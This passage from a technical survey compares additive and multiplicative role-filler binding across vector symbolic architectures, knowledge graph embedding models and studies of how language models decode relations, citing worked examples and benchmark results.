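McCoy and colleagues state that all major vector symbolic architectures are special cases of this formula. For Kanerva's codes, this is true only of the steps before the majority vote. W and b can convert between the two notations and produce the sum of the bound pairs, but the vote then applies a threshold to that sum, which no linear map can do.

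A good fit therefore doesn't identify the operator, as McCoy and colleagues acknowledge. They say they are committed only to what the family of operators shares, which is multiplicative binding followed by addition. But the formula also covers codes without that structure. If all roles have the same vector, the formula reduces to a plain sum of word vectors. With one-hot fillers and roles, W can give every filler-role pair an unrelated vector, which is the atomic code. A researcher can exclude the plain sum by comparing fits that use different roles, and the atomic code by testing the fit on pairs held out from fitting.

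The formula can also add a filler to its role. If every filler and role vector has one entry fixed at 1, the table contains copies of f and r, and W can output their sum. Addition loses the pairings when a hidden state holds several pairs, but with only one pair, subtracting the role returns the filler exactly. McCoy and colleagues treat each hidden state of their ordinary small transformers as a single pair, so a good fit to those states, even on pairs left out of the fit, would be compatible with addition.

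The choice among multiplicative operators may also matter less than the variety of designs suggests. Hiratani and Sompolinsky searched numerically for the best P for a single pair and found a rule based on the octonions, an eight-dimensional extension of the complex numbers, which reduced the error from 1/2 to 1/5. But when many pairs shared a vector much shorter than the full table, no choice of P did significantly better than a random one. They also note that multiplying the code by any invertible matrix changes nothing if the unbinding step applies the inverse.

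### Martin and Doumas's objection

Martin and Doumas (2019), in *Tensors and compositionality in neural systems*, argue that no brain could achieve the compositionality of human thought by multiplying roles and fillers. The target includes circular convolution as well as the tensor product. Their argument starts from the fact that the similarity of two bound pairs is the similarity of the fillers times the similarity of the roles. If *fuzzy* is a role with a vector of length 1, then

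(cactus ⊗ fuzzy) · (penguin ⊗ fuzzy) = cactus · penguin

If *cactus* and *penguin* have perpendicular vectors, both sides are zero, so sharing the role does not make the two pairs more alike. In behavioural experiments, however, people judged things in the same role to be similar even when they judged them dissimilar in isolation. Martin and Doumas conclude that multiplication violates the independence of role and filler. An earlier paper of theirs, *A mechanism for the cortical computation of hierarchical linguistic structure*, illustrates this independence with the sentence *fun games waste time*. Anyone who understands the sentence knows that *waste* can combine with other nouns without changing its meaning.

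Their alternative is to bind by timing. The units for a role and the units for its filler stay separate, and the network marks them as a pair by making them fire together or in close succession. Different pairs fire at different times. *Oscillations in working memory and neural binding* describes SHRUTI, a network of this kind, which represents the fact that Tom owns a book by giving Tom and the book separate phases of a repeating cycle. Each set of units has the same activity pattern whatever it is paired with, so *fuzzy* is represented the same way for a cactus as for a penguin.

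*A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* casts doubt on whether binding by timing can handle several levels of structure, because the firing would take many steps and need elaborate coordination. A pattern of firing over time also can't be stored directly in long-term memory. And timing couldn't explain how a single hidden state binds several pairs, because the state's numbers have no firing order.

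### Similarity is not recoverability

*A Phone in a Basket Looks Like a Knife in a Cup* defines role-filler independence as the capacity to bind arbitrary fillers to roles while preserving the identities of both. By this definition, a tensor product passes if the fillers and the roles are linearly independent. Let cactus = (1, 0), penguin = (0, 1) and fuzzy = (1, 0). The two bound pairs are

cactus ⊗ fuzzy = [[1, 0], [0, 0]]

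penguin ⊗ fuzzy = [[0, 0], [1, 0]]

Their dot product is zero, as in the objection. But unbinding with *fuzzy* still returns the correct fillers, (1, 0) from the first table and (0, 1) from the second. Adding the two rows of either table gives (1, 0), the vector for *fuzzy*. So one fixed linear operation recovers the role without being given the filler, even though the tables are orthogonal.

The experiments therefore count against the idea that people both represent a fuzzy cactus as a single product and judge similarity by comparing whole vectors. Choosing different vectors doesn't avoid the problem, because the identity holds for all vectors. But people might still represent a fuzzy cactus as a single product if they judge similarity by comparing roles and fillers separately.

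Lewis (2024), in *Grounded learning for compositional vector semantics*, comes closest to a published reply, but changes the representation. Lewis makes *fluffy* a filler with the role "adjective", so a fluffy cat is fluffy ⊗ adjective + cat ⊗ noun, scaled to length 1. If *cat* and *dog* have a similarity of 0.5 and the two roles are perpendicular, a fluffy cat and a fluffy dog have a similarity of (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. Adding *fluffy* to each noun gives the same figure if *fluffy* is perpendicular to both nouns. The tensor product can therefore reproduce the effect and still record which word is the noun, but only by making *fluffy* a filler, whereas Martin and Doumas treat it as a role.

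Lewis also doubts that a shared word should always increase similarity. A bright light and a bright student are arguably no more alike than a light and a student, and opening a book differs from opening a jar. Addition increases the similarity in both cases. Separate vectors for the senses of *bright* might fix the first example, but the two kinds of opening differ more subtly. Lewis prefers to treat an adjective as a matrix that multiplies the noun's vector, so that its effect can depend on the noun.

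The objection is stronger when applied to learning. Suppose a linear reader learns to detect *fuzzy* from cacti alone. The simplest weights it can learn are the table cactus ⊗ fuzzy, which give 1 for a fuzzy cactus but 0 for a fuzzy penguin. With an additive code, what it learned about *fuzzy* would carry over to penguins. To recognise the role in any filler, a reader of the multiplicative code needs either examples that cover the range of filler vectors or filler vectors that have something in common.

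## Relations as translations or bilinear maps in knowledge graph embeddings

Researchers designed the binding operators of the previous section by hand. Those working on databases of facts have instead spent more than a decade training additive and multiplicative models on the same data and comparing them.

A *knowledge graph* stores facts as triples of a head, a relation and a tail, such as (Paris, capital of, France). Even the largest graphs are missing facts. In *link prediction*, a model receives two parts of a triple, usually the head and the relation, and ranks every entity in the graph as a candidate for the missing part.

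A *knowledge graph embedding* model learns a vector for each entity and a vector or matrix for each relation. A fixed formula combines these into a score for any triple, and a higher score means the model predicts that the triple is more likely to be true. The model is trained to score known triples higher than altered ones, in which another entity replaces the head or the tail.

To test a model, researchers hold back some true triples and note where the right answer comes in each ranking. *Hits@10* is the share of queries for which it comes in the top ten. *Mean reciprocal rank*, or MRR, is the average of 1 divided by the right answer's rank, so a model that ranks the right answer first on one query and fourth on another has an MRR of 0.625. The usual "filtered" versions remove other known correct answers from each ranking so that a model isn't penalized for placing them higher.

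### Adding the relation or multiplying by it

In 2013, Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, introduced TransE, which treats a relation as a shift. If h, r and t are the vectors for the head, relation and tail, the score is

−‖h + r − t‖

so a triple scores best when the head plus the relation lands exactly on the tail. Let Paris be (1, 2), France (3, 1) and *capital of* (2, −1). Then Paris + *capital of* = France, and if Rome is (0, 1), the same shift puts Italy at (2, 0). Bordes and colleagues cite the word analogies that also gave the linear representation hypothesis its early appeal, though their main motive was that shifts suit hierarchies. In a drawing of a family tree, the same downward step leads from any parent to the level of the children.

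Nickel, Tresp and Kriegel (2011), in *A Three-Way Model for Collective Learning on Multi-Relational Data*, had already taken the multiplicative route with RESCAL. It gives each relation a matrix M_r and scores a triple as

hᵀM_r t = Σ hᵢ (M_r)ᵢⱼ tⱼ

This sum weights each entry of the outer product h ⊗ t by the matching entry of M_r, so M_r acts as a linear probe on the tensor product of the head and tail embeddings. Nickel also discussed the tensor product in his thesis as a principled way to represent structured data in vector spaces.

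A full matrix for every relation takes many parameters, and later models restrict it.

| Model | Score | What the relation does |
|---|---|---|
| TransE | −‖h + r − t‖ | Shifts the head |
| RESCAL | hᵀM_r t | Applies any matrix |
| DistMult | Σ hᵢ rᵢ tᵢ | Weights each coordinate |
| ComplEx | Re(Σ hᵢ rᵢ t̄ᵢ) | Rotates and rescales each complex coordinate |
| TuckER | Σ Wᵢⱼₖ hᵢ rⱼ tₖ | Mixes a set of shared matrices |
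| RotatE | −‖h ∘ r − t‖, with every \|rᵢ\| = 1 | Rotates each complex coordinate |

ComplEx, from *Complex Embeddings for Simple Link Prediction* (2016), uses complex numbers. Re takes the real part, and the bar over t flips the sign of its imaginary part. In TuckER, from *TuckER* (2019), all relations share the table W, which combines a given head and relation into one vector by the same formula that Hiratani and Sompolinsky use for compressed binding. With a suitable W, TuckER becomes any of the other bilinear models. HolE, a related model, replaces the full outer product of head and tail with Plate's circular correlation.

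RotatE is harder to place. Its score, which Sun, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *RotatE*, introduced, is a distance, and ∘ stands for multiplication entry by entry. *RatE* (2020) describes the model as a natural extension of TransE. But squaring the distance gives

−‖h ∘ r − t‖² = 2 Re(Σ hᵢ rᵢ t̄ᵢ) − ‖h‖² − ‖t‖²

because a rotation leaves the length of h unchanged. Apart from the two lengths, this is the ComplEx score with relations limited to pure rotations. RotatE actually adds up absolute differences instead of squaring them, so the match isn't exact, but the relation still multiplies the head. By that criterion RotatE belongs with the multiplicative models.

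### Where the head meets the tail

The same expansion for TransE gives

−‖h + r − t‖² = 2h·t + 2r·t − 2r·h − ‖h‖² − ‖r‖² − ‖t‖²

Only one term in TransE's expanded score, 2h·t, involves both the head and the tail, and it does not contain r, so TransE compares head and tail in the same way for every relation. The relation can only shift a tail's score by the same amount for all heads (through r·t) and a head's score by the same amount for all tails (through r·h). In hᵀM_r t, by contrast, the matrix M_r gives each pairing of a head feature with a tail feature its own weight, which can differ between relations.

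Suppose Ann likes tea and dislikes coffee, while Bob likes coffee and dislikes tea. Under either relation, call an entity's *lean* its score with tea minus its score with coffee. The expansion gives

Ann's lean − Bob's lean = 2(Ann − Bob)·(tea − coffee)

with no r on the right-hand side. For *likes*, the difference has to be positive, since Ann's right answer is tea and Bob's is coffee. For *dislikes*, it has to be negative. No choice of vectors can satisfy both conditions, however many dimensions they have.

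With multiplication, one number per entity or relation is enough. Let Ann, tea and *likes* be 1, and let Bob, coffee and *dislikes* be −1. DistMult scores a triple by multiplying its three numbers, which gives 1 for all four true triples and −1 for the four false ones.

Bordes and colleagues did the expansion themselves and concluded that TransE encodes only "2-way interactions". They expected it to fail on data where all three parts of a triple interact, and it performed worse than RESCAL on a small dataset of kinship relations.

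The proof above assumes Euclidean distance. TransE can also use the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates, and Bordes and colleagues chose it for two of their three datasets. With the L1 distance, the relation can affect how head and tail interact. A large entry in r pushes the difference in that coordinate far from zero, where the absolute value is linear, so head and tail no longer interact there. Three dimensions are enough to fit the example, with Ann = (0, 0, 0), Bob = (1, 1, 0), tea = (0, 1, 0), coffee = (1, 0, 1), *likes* = (0, 10, 10) and *dislikes* = (10, 0, −10).

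Even in the Euclidean case, the sum h + r preserves the information in h and r, because it holds only one pair. The problem is how TransE uses the sum to score tails. If all entity vectors have length 1, as Bordes and colleagues require, TransE ranks tails by (h + r)·t, while RESCAL ranks them by (M_rᵀh)·t. Both models take a dot product with t, which acts as a linear probe, but TransE applies it to a sum and RESCAL to a product. A non-linear layer between the sum and the probe could solve the problem by separating *Ann + likes* from *Ann + dislikes*. Language models have many such layers, so the failure of TransE does not directly apply to them.

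### Symmetric, one-to-many and one-way relations

A relation such as *adjoins* holds in both directions. If TransE fits both directions exactly, then h + r = t and t + r = h, which gives 2r = 0. The relation vector must therefore be zero, so the head and tail must have the same vector.

One-to-many relations cause a similar collapse. If a head has two correct tails and both fit exactly, then t₁ = h + r = t₂, so the two tails are interchangeable in every other relation.

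However, training only requires true triples to score higher than false ones by some margin, not to fit exactly. Under Euclidean distance, a triple and its reverse get the same score whenever r is perpendicular to t − h, so a symmetric relation can have a nonzero r. Several tails can also have different embeddings near h + r.

The collapse still shows in practice. Bordes and colleagues list nine places as TransE's top predictions for the neighbours of Camden County, in southern New Jersey. They include Essex and Passaic Counties, in the north of the state, and New Jersey itself. A zero vector for *adjoins* would make it an equivalence relation, because each county would have the same vector as its neighbours, their neighbours, and so on across the state.

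The evidence on one-to-many relations is less clear. On FB15k, a dataset with 14,951 Freebase entities, TransE ranked the correct entity in the top ten for 65.7% of queries when predicting the head of a one-to-many relation, but for only 19.7% when predicting the tail. The three other relational models in that comparison, one of them bilinear, scored only 13% to 15% on tails, so translation alone cannot explain TransE's low score.

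DistMult can't distinguish the direction of a relation, because swapping h and t doesn't change its score Σ hᵢ rᵢ tᵢ. It gives (Ann, parent of, Bob) and (Bob, parent of, Ann) equal scores, no matter how many dimensions the embeddings have.

ComplEx fixes this by flipping the sign of the tail's imaginary part. With one complex number per item, let Ann be 1, Bob i and *parent of* i:

Ann parent of Bob: Re(1 · i · (−i)) = 1

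Bob parent of Ann: Re(i · i · 1) = −1

In ComplEx, swapping the two entities leaves the score unchanged if the relation vector has only real entries, and reverses its sign if the entries are all imaginary. A vector with both real and imaginary parts can represent relations that hold in both directions for only some pairs. Written in real numbers, each complex coordinate a + bi of the relation becomes a 2-by-2 block [[a, b], [−b, a]], and the b entries make the score depend on the order of the entities. ComplEx is thus a version of RESCAL with these blocks along the diagonal of M_r, where DistMult has single numbers.

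*Complex and Holographic Embeddings of Knowledge Graphs* (2017) tested ComplEx and HolE on two random 50-by-50 tables of facts, one symmetric and one in which every fact had the opposite truth value from its reverse. ComplEx learned both with perfect average precision. HolE needed twice the rank to do the same, which the paper attributes to ComplEx having twice as many parameters at the same rank.

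RotatE also handles symmetric relations. Rotating a coordinate by 180 degrees twice returns it to its original value, so if every rᵢ is 1 or −1, then h ∘ r = t and t ∘ r = h can both hold with h different from t. RotatE does not solve the one-to-many problem, because h ∘ r is still a single point.

### What each model can fit, and at what size

Wang, Gemulla and Li (2018), in *On Multi-Relational Link Prediction with Bilinear Models*, asked which models can represent every possible set of facts. They call a model *universal* if, for each relation, it can produce any ranking of all pairs of entities. A universal model can therefore rank every true triple of a relation above every false one. For N entities and K relations, their results and the known bound for TuckER are as follows.

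| Model | Can fit any set of triples | Dimensions that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| TransE | No | None |
| DistMult | No | None |
| RESCAL | Yes | N |
| HolE | Yes | 2KN + 1 |
| ComplEx | Yes | KN |
| TuckER | Yes | N for entities, K for relations |

The proof that TransE fails uses triples whose head and tail are the same entity. Here h + r − h = r, so the score is −‖r‖ for every entity. TransE therefore cannot represent an election in which one candidate voted for herself and another did not, whatever distance measure it uses. However, the proof compares scores for different heads, which link prediction never does, since each query has its own ranking. The tea and coffee example shows that Euclidean TransE can also fail within the rankings of individual queries.

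Wang and colleagues also show that a RESCAL model with 2d + 1 dimensions can reproduce the rankings of any TransE model with d dimensions. They add constants and the vector's squared length to each entity vector, so that multiplication produces the terms of the expanded TransE score. However, some two-dimensional RESCAL models have no TransE equivalent of any size. Additive scores are in this sense a special case of bilinear ones, much as the linearly transformed TPR could reproduce a sum when the vectors contained a fixed 1.

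The proof that RESCAL is universal gives every entity a one-hot vector, so that hᵀM_r t picks out a single cell of M_r and the matrix is a lookup table of the facts about that relation. *Tucker decomposition-based Temporal Knowledge Graph Completion* (2020) uses the same construction for a version of TuckER with timestamps, setting each cell of the shared table to 1 for a true fact and −1 for a false one.

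A lookup table can store any facts but cannot predict a missing one because, like the atomic code, it has an unrelated entry for every pair. It is also very large. On FB15k, each relation would need a matrix of about 224 million numbers, and the bound for ComplEx is about 20 million dimensions per entity. *TuckER* points out that real facts follow patterns, without which "nothing unknown could be predicted", and that useful models should need far fewer dimensions than the bound. Wang and colleagues derive a smaller requirement for RESCAL and ComplEx that depends on how regular each relation's table of facts is. Universality therefore guarantees that a model can represent any pattern, but gives no reason to expect that training will find the right one.

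### Why the benchmarks favoured addition at first

TransE outperformed RESCAL in their first comparison, despite being less expressive. Bordes and colleagues tested both on FB15k and on WN, which contains 40,943 word senses from the lexical database WordNet.

| Model | WN, Hits@10 | FB15k, Hits@10 | Parameters on FB15k |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransE without the relation vector | 38.2% | 6.3% | 0.75 million |
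| RESCAL | 52.8% | 44.1% | 87.8 million |
| TransE | 89.2% | 47.1% | 0.81 million |

These results are filtered. The large gap between the first and last rows shows that the shifts carry information about relations. TransE also learned new relations from little data, reaching 18% on Hits@10 after seeing ten examples of each of 40 new relations, with the entity vectors held fixed.

Bordes and colleagues attributed TransE's accuracy to its simplicity, and thought that more expressive models were harder to train. They reported that one such model, which could in principle reproduce TransE, fitted even its training triples less well. But TransE and RESCAL differed in training method as well as scoring function. TransE used stochastic gradient descent on a ranking loss, while RESCAL used alternating least squares without regularisation, a penalty that discourages overfitting, because the datasets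 were too large to include it. Differences in accuracy could come from the scoring function or the training method.

In *Knowledge Base Completion*, Kadlec, Bajgar and Kleindienst (2017) trained DistMult, one of the simplest models, with a different loss function. They concluded that the gains reported for newer models across the field might come from tuning and training objectives instead of better architectures.

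In *You Can Teach an Old Dog New Tricks!*, Ruffinelli, Broscheit and Gemulla (2020) then retrained five models in a common setup. They used two harder datasets, FB15K-237 from Freebase and WNRR from WordNet, and tried about 200 combinations of settings for most models, including the loss function, optimiser, regularisation and vector size. The table gives filtered MRR in per cent, with each model's first published figure before the arrow and its retrained figure after it.

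| Model | FB15K-237 | WNRR |
|---|---|---|
| TransE | 29.4 → 31.3 | 22.6 → 22.8 |
| RESCAL | 27.0 → 35.7 | 42.0 → 46.7 |
| DistMult | 24.1 → 34.3 | 43.0 → 45.2 |
| ComplEx | 24.7 → 34.8 | 44.0 → 47.5 |
| ConvE, a convolutional network | 32.5 → 33.9 | 43.0 → 44.2 |

Before retraining, TransE scored higher than all three bilinear models on FB15K-237, but afterward it scored 3.0 to 4.4 points lower than they did. RESCAL, the oldest of the five models, then scored highest among them. It almost matched the 35.8 reported for TuckER and beat the 33.8 reported for RotatE.

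Much of the improvement depended on the loss function. Bordes and colleagues had used a margin loss, which falls to zero once a true triple outscores an altered one by a set amount. *Cross-entropy*, which Kadlec and colleagues had used for DistMult, turns the scores of all the candidates in a comparison into probabilities, and training raises the probability of the true one. Cross-entropy gave the best result for every model on both datasets. Without it, the best ComplEx model on FB15K-237 scored 3.8 points lower on the validation data. That drop is much larger than the gap between the best and worst retrained bilinear models, which was 1.4 points on the test data.

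The remaining gap between TransE and the bilinear models is less certain than the table suggests. TransE got only about 60 trials because it worked with fewer of the training methods. Ruffinelli and colleagues also cite a TransE result of 33.3 on FB15K-237 from the RotatE paper, which would narrow the gap on that dataset to between 1.0 and 2.4 points.

On WNRR the gap in MRR is much larger, with TransE scoring half as high as RESCAL, but TransE's Hits@10 is slightly higher, at 52.0% against 51.7%. TransE often ranks the right answer in the top ten but seldom first. Symmetric relations may be part of the reason. WordNet has several, such as the link between a noun and a verb derived from it. If TransE gives such a relation a vector close to zero, the entity nearest to h + r is h itself, which would take first place and push the right answer down.

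DistMult gives the strongest reason not to treat benchmark accuracy as a measure of expressiveness. It gives a triple and its reverse the same score, so it cannot represent a relation's direction, yet after retraining it trailed ComplEx by only 0.5 points on FB15K-237 and 2.3 on WNRR. This defect rarely affects the test results. For example, DistMult scores (New Orleans, born in, Lil Wayne) as highly as the true triple (Lil Wayne, born in, New Orleans), but the test includes no query for the birthplace of New Orleans. The symmetry lowers accuracy only when a wrong answer stands in the reverse relation to the head, as when the query is for Ann's child and the model returns Ann's mother.

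The proofs support multiplication over translation, and so do the results from retrained models, though by a smaller and less certain margin. A model that could not represent many of the facts in a dataset might still score well on it, because the facts it gets wrong seldom affect the ranking. For years, a model that could represent all of them scored worse than a less expressive one, largely because of how researchers trained it.

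### A limit that both kinds of score share

*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction* (Badreddine, van Krieken and Serafini, 2025) identifies a constraint in the scoring step of all models that combine the head and relation into one vector q and score a tail t as q·t. These include all the bilinear models and most neural ones.

If three entities have the one-dimensional vectors 1, 2 and 3, a positive q ranks them 3, 2, 1 and a negative q ranks them 1, 2, 3. The other four orders are impossible, no matter how powerful the network that computes q is. In general, some orders of N entities are impossible whenever the vectors have fewer than N − 1 dimensions. Knowledge graphs can have millions of entities, while the vectors typically have a few hundred or a few thousand dimensions.

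However, a model only has to rank the correct tails of each query above the incorrect ones, not produce every possible order. Badreddine and colleagues show that 2c + 1 dimensions are enough for this ranking, where c is the largest number of correct tails for any query. Their construction places the entities at positions 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gives the entity at position p the vector (1, p, p², …). The entries of q are the coefficients of a polynomial, and q·t is its value at the position of t. Putting a root on either side of each correct tail makes the polynomial positive at the correct tails and negative at all other entities.

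For FB15k-237 this gives 8,729 dimensions. Placing entities that are often correct for the same query next to each other lowers the figure to 1,185, because one pair of roots can then enclose several tails. For ogbl-biokg, a denser biomedical graph with 93,773 entities, the same ordering method gives 6,051. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, so a smaller model may still succeed. But a bilinear model may need more, because its formula for q cannot produce every polynomial.

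The limit matters less when only the top answer counts. If the entity vectors are spread around a circle, two dimensions are enough to rank any one of them first. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) finds that the corresponding limit in the output layers of language models does not affect which token ranks highest.

Badreddine and colleagues tried to get around the limit by computing four probability distributions from each q, through separate small networks, and averaging them with learned weights. The averaging is non-linear in the scores, so the possible rankings are no longer confined to a space of so few dimensions. With vectors of 1,000 entries, this raised the MRR of DistMult on ogbl-biokg from 0.801 to 0.837. A control that kept the extra network but computed only one distribution, with no averaging, reached 0.821, so more than half of the gain came from the extra network. On the smaller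 FB15k-237, the change lowered DistMult's MRR from 0.331 to 0.311, which fits the prediction that the limit matters mainly for large, dense graphs.

Scoring by distance does not obviously avoid this limit, since a distance-based model needs at least N − 1 dimensions to be able to label any possible set of tails as correct, compared with N for a dot product. On ogbl-biokg, RotatE did about as well as ordinary DistMult and TransE did slightly worse, while DistMult with the averaged output clearly beat both distance-based models. On that graph, changing how the model computed scores from the combined vector made more difference than whether it used addition or multiplication to form that vector.

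## How language models map a subject to its attribute

A language model learns to complete *The capital of Poland is* with *Warsaw* by predicting text, without the scoring formula that designers choose for a knowledge graph embedding. One 2023 study described the model as adding the same vector for every country, as TransE does, while another described the computation as close to multiplication by a matrix specific to the relation. Both studies did their most detailed experiments on models that are now old and small.

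### Adding an offset

Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each hidden state separately. Each part adds its output vector to the hidden state. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, applied a language model's output head, which normally scores candidates for the next token, after every layer. When they asked GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer model, for the capital of Poland, the top token was *Poland* in layers 15 to 18 and *Warsaw* from layer 19 on. The top token changed when the feed-forward part of layer 19 added its vector.

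To test whether this vector works for other countries, they saved it and ran the model on repeated strings such as *table mug free China*, which contain no hint of capital cities. They replaced the feed-forward output in layers 18 to 23 with the saved vector, and *Beijing* became the model's top prediction. They did the same for capitalizing words and forming past tenses, each time with a vector from a single prompt.

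| Task | Right answer on top | No real effect |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 21.3% | 37% |
| Word to capitalised word | 53.5% | 4% |
| Verb to past tense | 7.8% | 19% |

The right answer usually moved up the ranking even when it did not reach the top. For capitals, its average rank rose from about tenth to third. In GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, the method worked well for capital letters but only weakly for the other two tasks.

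Merullo and colleagues concluded that the model uses offsets only for one-to-one relations. In three tasks that were not one-to-one, such as naming a country's language, the subject never became prominent before the answer did. The absence of this two-stage pattern is indirect evidence, because it does not show that an offset failed. Noun plurals, which are one-to-one, mostly lacked the pattern too.

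An offset also shares a limit with TransE. The output head scores each token by the dot product of its vector with the hidden state, so the offset changes a given token's score by the same amount for every country. It can raise the scores of capitals as a group, but the preference for Beijing over Warsaw has to come from the hidden state to which the offset is added. This holds only approximately, because the model rescales the hidden state before scoring and the attention sublayers still run. The limit would explain errors such as giving Vienna as the capital of Armenia.

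### Applying an affine map

An *affine* map multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for one that starts from s, the hidden state at the subject's last token in an intermediate layer, and ends at o, the final hidden state from which the model predicts the answer:

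o ≈ βW_r s + b_r

They computed W_r from the model's derivatives instead of training it. The *Jacobian* of o with respect to s is the matrix of derivatives that describe how much each entry of o changes for a small change in each entry of s. W_r is the average Jacobian over eight example subjects, and b_r is the average, over the same subjects, of o minus the Jacobian times s. This estimate understated how much o changes with s, so they multiplied W_r by a constant β, which was 2.25 for GPT-J.

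A map's *faithfulness* is how often, for new subjects, it predicts the same first token as the full model. Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations in GPT-J, GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-13B, using only facts each model got right. In GPT-J, faithfulness averaged 59% and exceeded 60% for almost half the relations.

They also tested whether the model uses the information the map extracts from s. If the map is right, its approximate inverse gives the change in s that should switch the model's answer for Miles Davis's instrument from *trumpet* to *guitar*. They made such changes and recorded how often the new answer became the model's top prediction.

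| Relation, in GPT-J | Faithfulness | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective to comparative | 98% | 94% |
| Country to capital | 88% | 99% |
| Athlete to sport | 76% | 94% |
| Company to headquarters | 21% | 49% |
| Person to father | 7% | 28% |
| Company to CEO | 6% | 31% |

GPT-J could name the CEOs of 69 companies, so the low score is not due to missing knowledge. The relations with the lowest scores were those whose answers are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there may be too many possible names for the model to encode them linearly at a single layer.

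They also tried a pure offset, s + b, which was less faithful than the affine map for every type of relation. This is compatible with Merullo and colleagues' finding, because the two studies cover different parts of the network and a model could do both. The affine map runs from the subject's token in an early or middle layer to the last token in the final layer, so W_r includes the effect of attention carrying information between the two tokens. The offset acts only in the last layers, after *Poland* has reached the final token.

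*Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) argues that word arithmetic works in language models only within a subspace of the hidden state that holds meaning, separate from information such as spelling. Restricting a vector to a subspace means multiplying it by a matrix, so even adding an offset may depend on a matrix, though the same matrix could serve many relations.

### What the map reads from the subject

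Faithfulness can overstate how well a map captures a relation. With β = 0, the map gives the same answer for every subject in a relation, yet it scored 17% on average. The 69 universities in the data share only 37 first tokens in GPT-J's vocabulary, so a map can be scored as correct for predicting *University*. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) warns about such default answers, but its affine maps beat the most common answer by 33 to 37 percentage points.

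In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) found the same contrast between relations in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B, where faithfulness was 87.5% for capitals and 7.5% for fathers. They then predicted these scores without using the relation. They put each subject into the prompt "{} is known for", applied Jacobians averaged over other subjects of the same type, and recorded how highly the result ranked the answer the model gives when asked about the relation. Across 28 relations, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness. Much of the difference between relations therefore seems to depend on how prominent the answer already is in the subject's hidden state. Gender is an exception because the map has only two possible answers, so it can score well even though people aren't known for their gender.

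*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) supports the same interpretation. In five language models, linear probes predicted the attribute's output-head vector from the subject's hidden state, including for subjects the probes weren't trained on.

So the hidden state for *France* appears to hold several attributes at once, and W_r selects one. In tensor product terms, the relation is the role, the object is the filler, and W_r unbinds the filler from the role. But, like any linear probe, W_r would work equally well on an atomic code, in which each relation-object pair, such as Paris-as-capital, has its own unrelated vector. Success on new countries doesn't rule this out, because the Jacobian comes from the model's own weights, and the model may have learned each capital separately in training.

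### A family of relation matrices is a tensor

Each entry of a relation's matrix W_r has two indices, one for the subject's coordinate and one for the object's. Stacking the matrices for many relations adds a third index and forms a *third-order tensor*, a three-dimensional block of numbers. GPT-J's hidden states have 4,096 entries, so the block for 47 relations contains about 788 million numbers.

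In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) asked how small such a block can be made. Their simpler design has the same form as TuckER. Three matrices shrink the subject, relation and object vectors, and a small core tensor connects them. With inner sizes of 50, 30 and 50, which lie in the range they tried, the design has about 607,000 parameters. They kept GPT-J fixed and trained only the small tensor to predict the correct objects.

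Tensors with fewer than a million parameters were more accurate than 47 separate Jacobian maps, which averaged 41%. That comparison favors the tensors, since each Jacobian map used only eight examples. The tensors also beat low-rank matrices trained one relation at a time on the same objective, which is better evidence that the relations share structure. Christ and colleagues trained new maps instead of compressing the Jacobians, so the result shows how small a working set of maps can be but doesn't measure the size of GPT-J's own maps. They measured the tensors' accuracy on facts used in training. On held-out facts from a larger set of 79 relations, average accuracy was 42%, compared with 30% for always giving the most common answer.

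Researchers applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation to find out what the relations share. Maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a character trait were interchangeable, at around 65% each. The occupation map did better on traits than the trait map did. Maps that return a country worked across landmarks and languages, and maps for antonyms worked across adjectives and nouns. Another group of maps repeated part of the subject, which is enough to get from a chip's name to its maker. Some expected groups did not appear, and the relations about age had nothing in common.

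Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as "country", rather than particular relations. A map for *landmark in country* seems to find whichever country is prominent in the subject's hidden state. This fits Rohweder and colleagues' later finding that prominence predicts faithfulness.

### Linear in the subject, or bilinear in subject and relation

For a fixed relation, the affine maps of Hernandez and colleagues are linear in the subject, apart from a constant. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) also defines relational linearity for one query at a time, so its definition does not relate the matrix for *capital of* to the matrix for *currency of*.

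A map that is *bilinear* in subject and relation is more restrictive. It gives each relation a vector r and computes

oₖ = Σ Tᵢⱼₖ sᵢ rⱼ

so that the matrix for a relation is itself a linear function of r. Suppose r = (1, 0) gives the matrix [[1, 0], [0, 1]] and r = (0, 1) gives [[0, 1], [1, 0]]. A subject s = (2, 1) then maps to (2, 1) under the first relation and to (1, 2) under the second. Under a third relation with r = (1, 1), it has to map to the sum, (3, 3).

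If the relation vectors are one-hot, the formula fits any collection of matrices, just as atomic pairs fit any set of bindings. It is a substantive claim only if the relation vectors come from another source or it can predict the matrix for a relation left out of training. Christ and colleagues tested the formula with relation vectors taken from the language model.

On general knowledge, the tensor produced good maps for a new relation only when the training set contained a nearly interchangeable one. It did far better on arithmetic, averaging 96% on relations of the form *number plus X* and *number minus X* after training on others of the same form. With random relation vectors, it could still memorise the training facts but did much worse on held-out ones.

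The arithmetic result is weak evidence for multiplication because an offset can also add X. If numbers lie along a line, TransE gets n + X by moving X steps from n. Christ and colleagues append a constant 1 to each subject vector, so their tensor can reproduce this shift if the relation vectors share a component.

### Bilinear structure and the reversal curse

A language model that has learned "A is B" often fails to infer "B is A", which is known as the *reversal curse*. For example, a model can learn that Tom is Ann's son and still be unable to name Tom's mother. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trained small transformers from scratch to see whether the curse depends on how a model represents relations.

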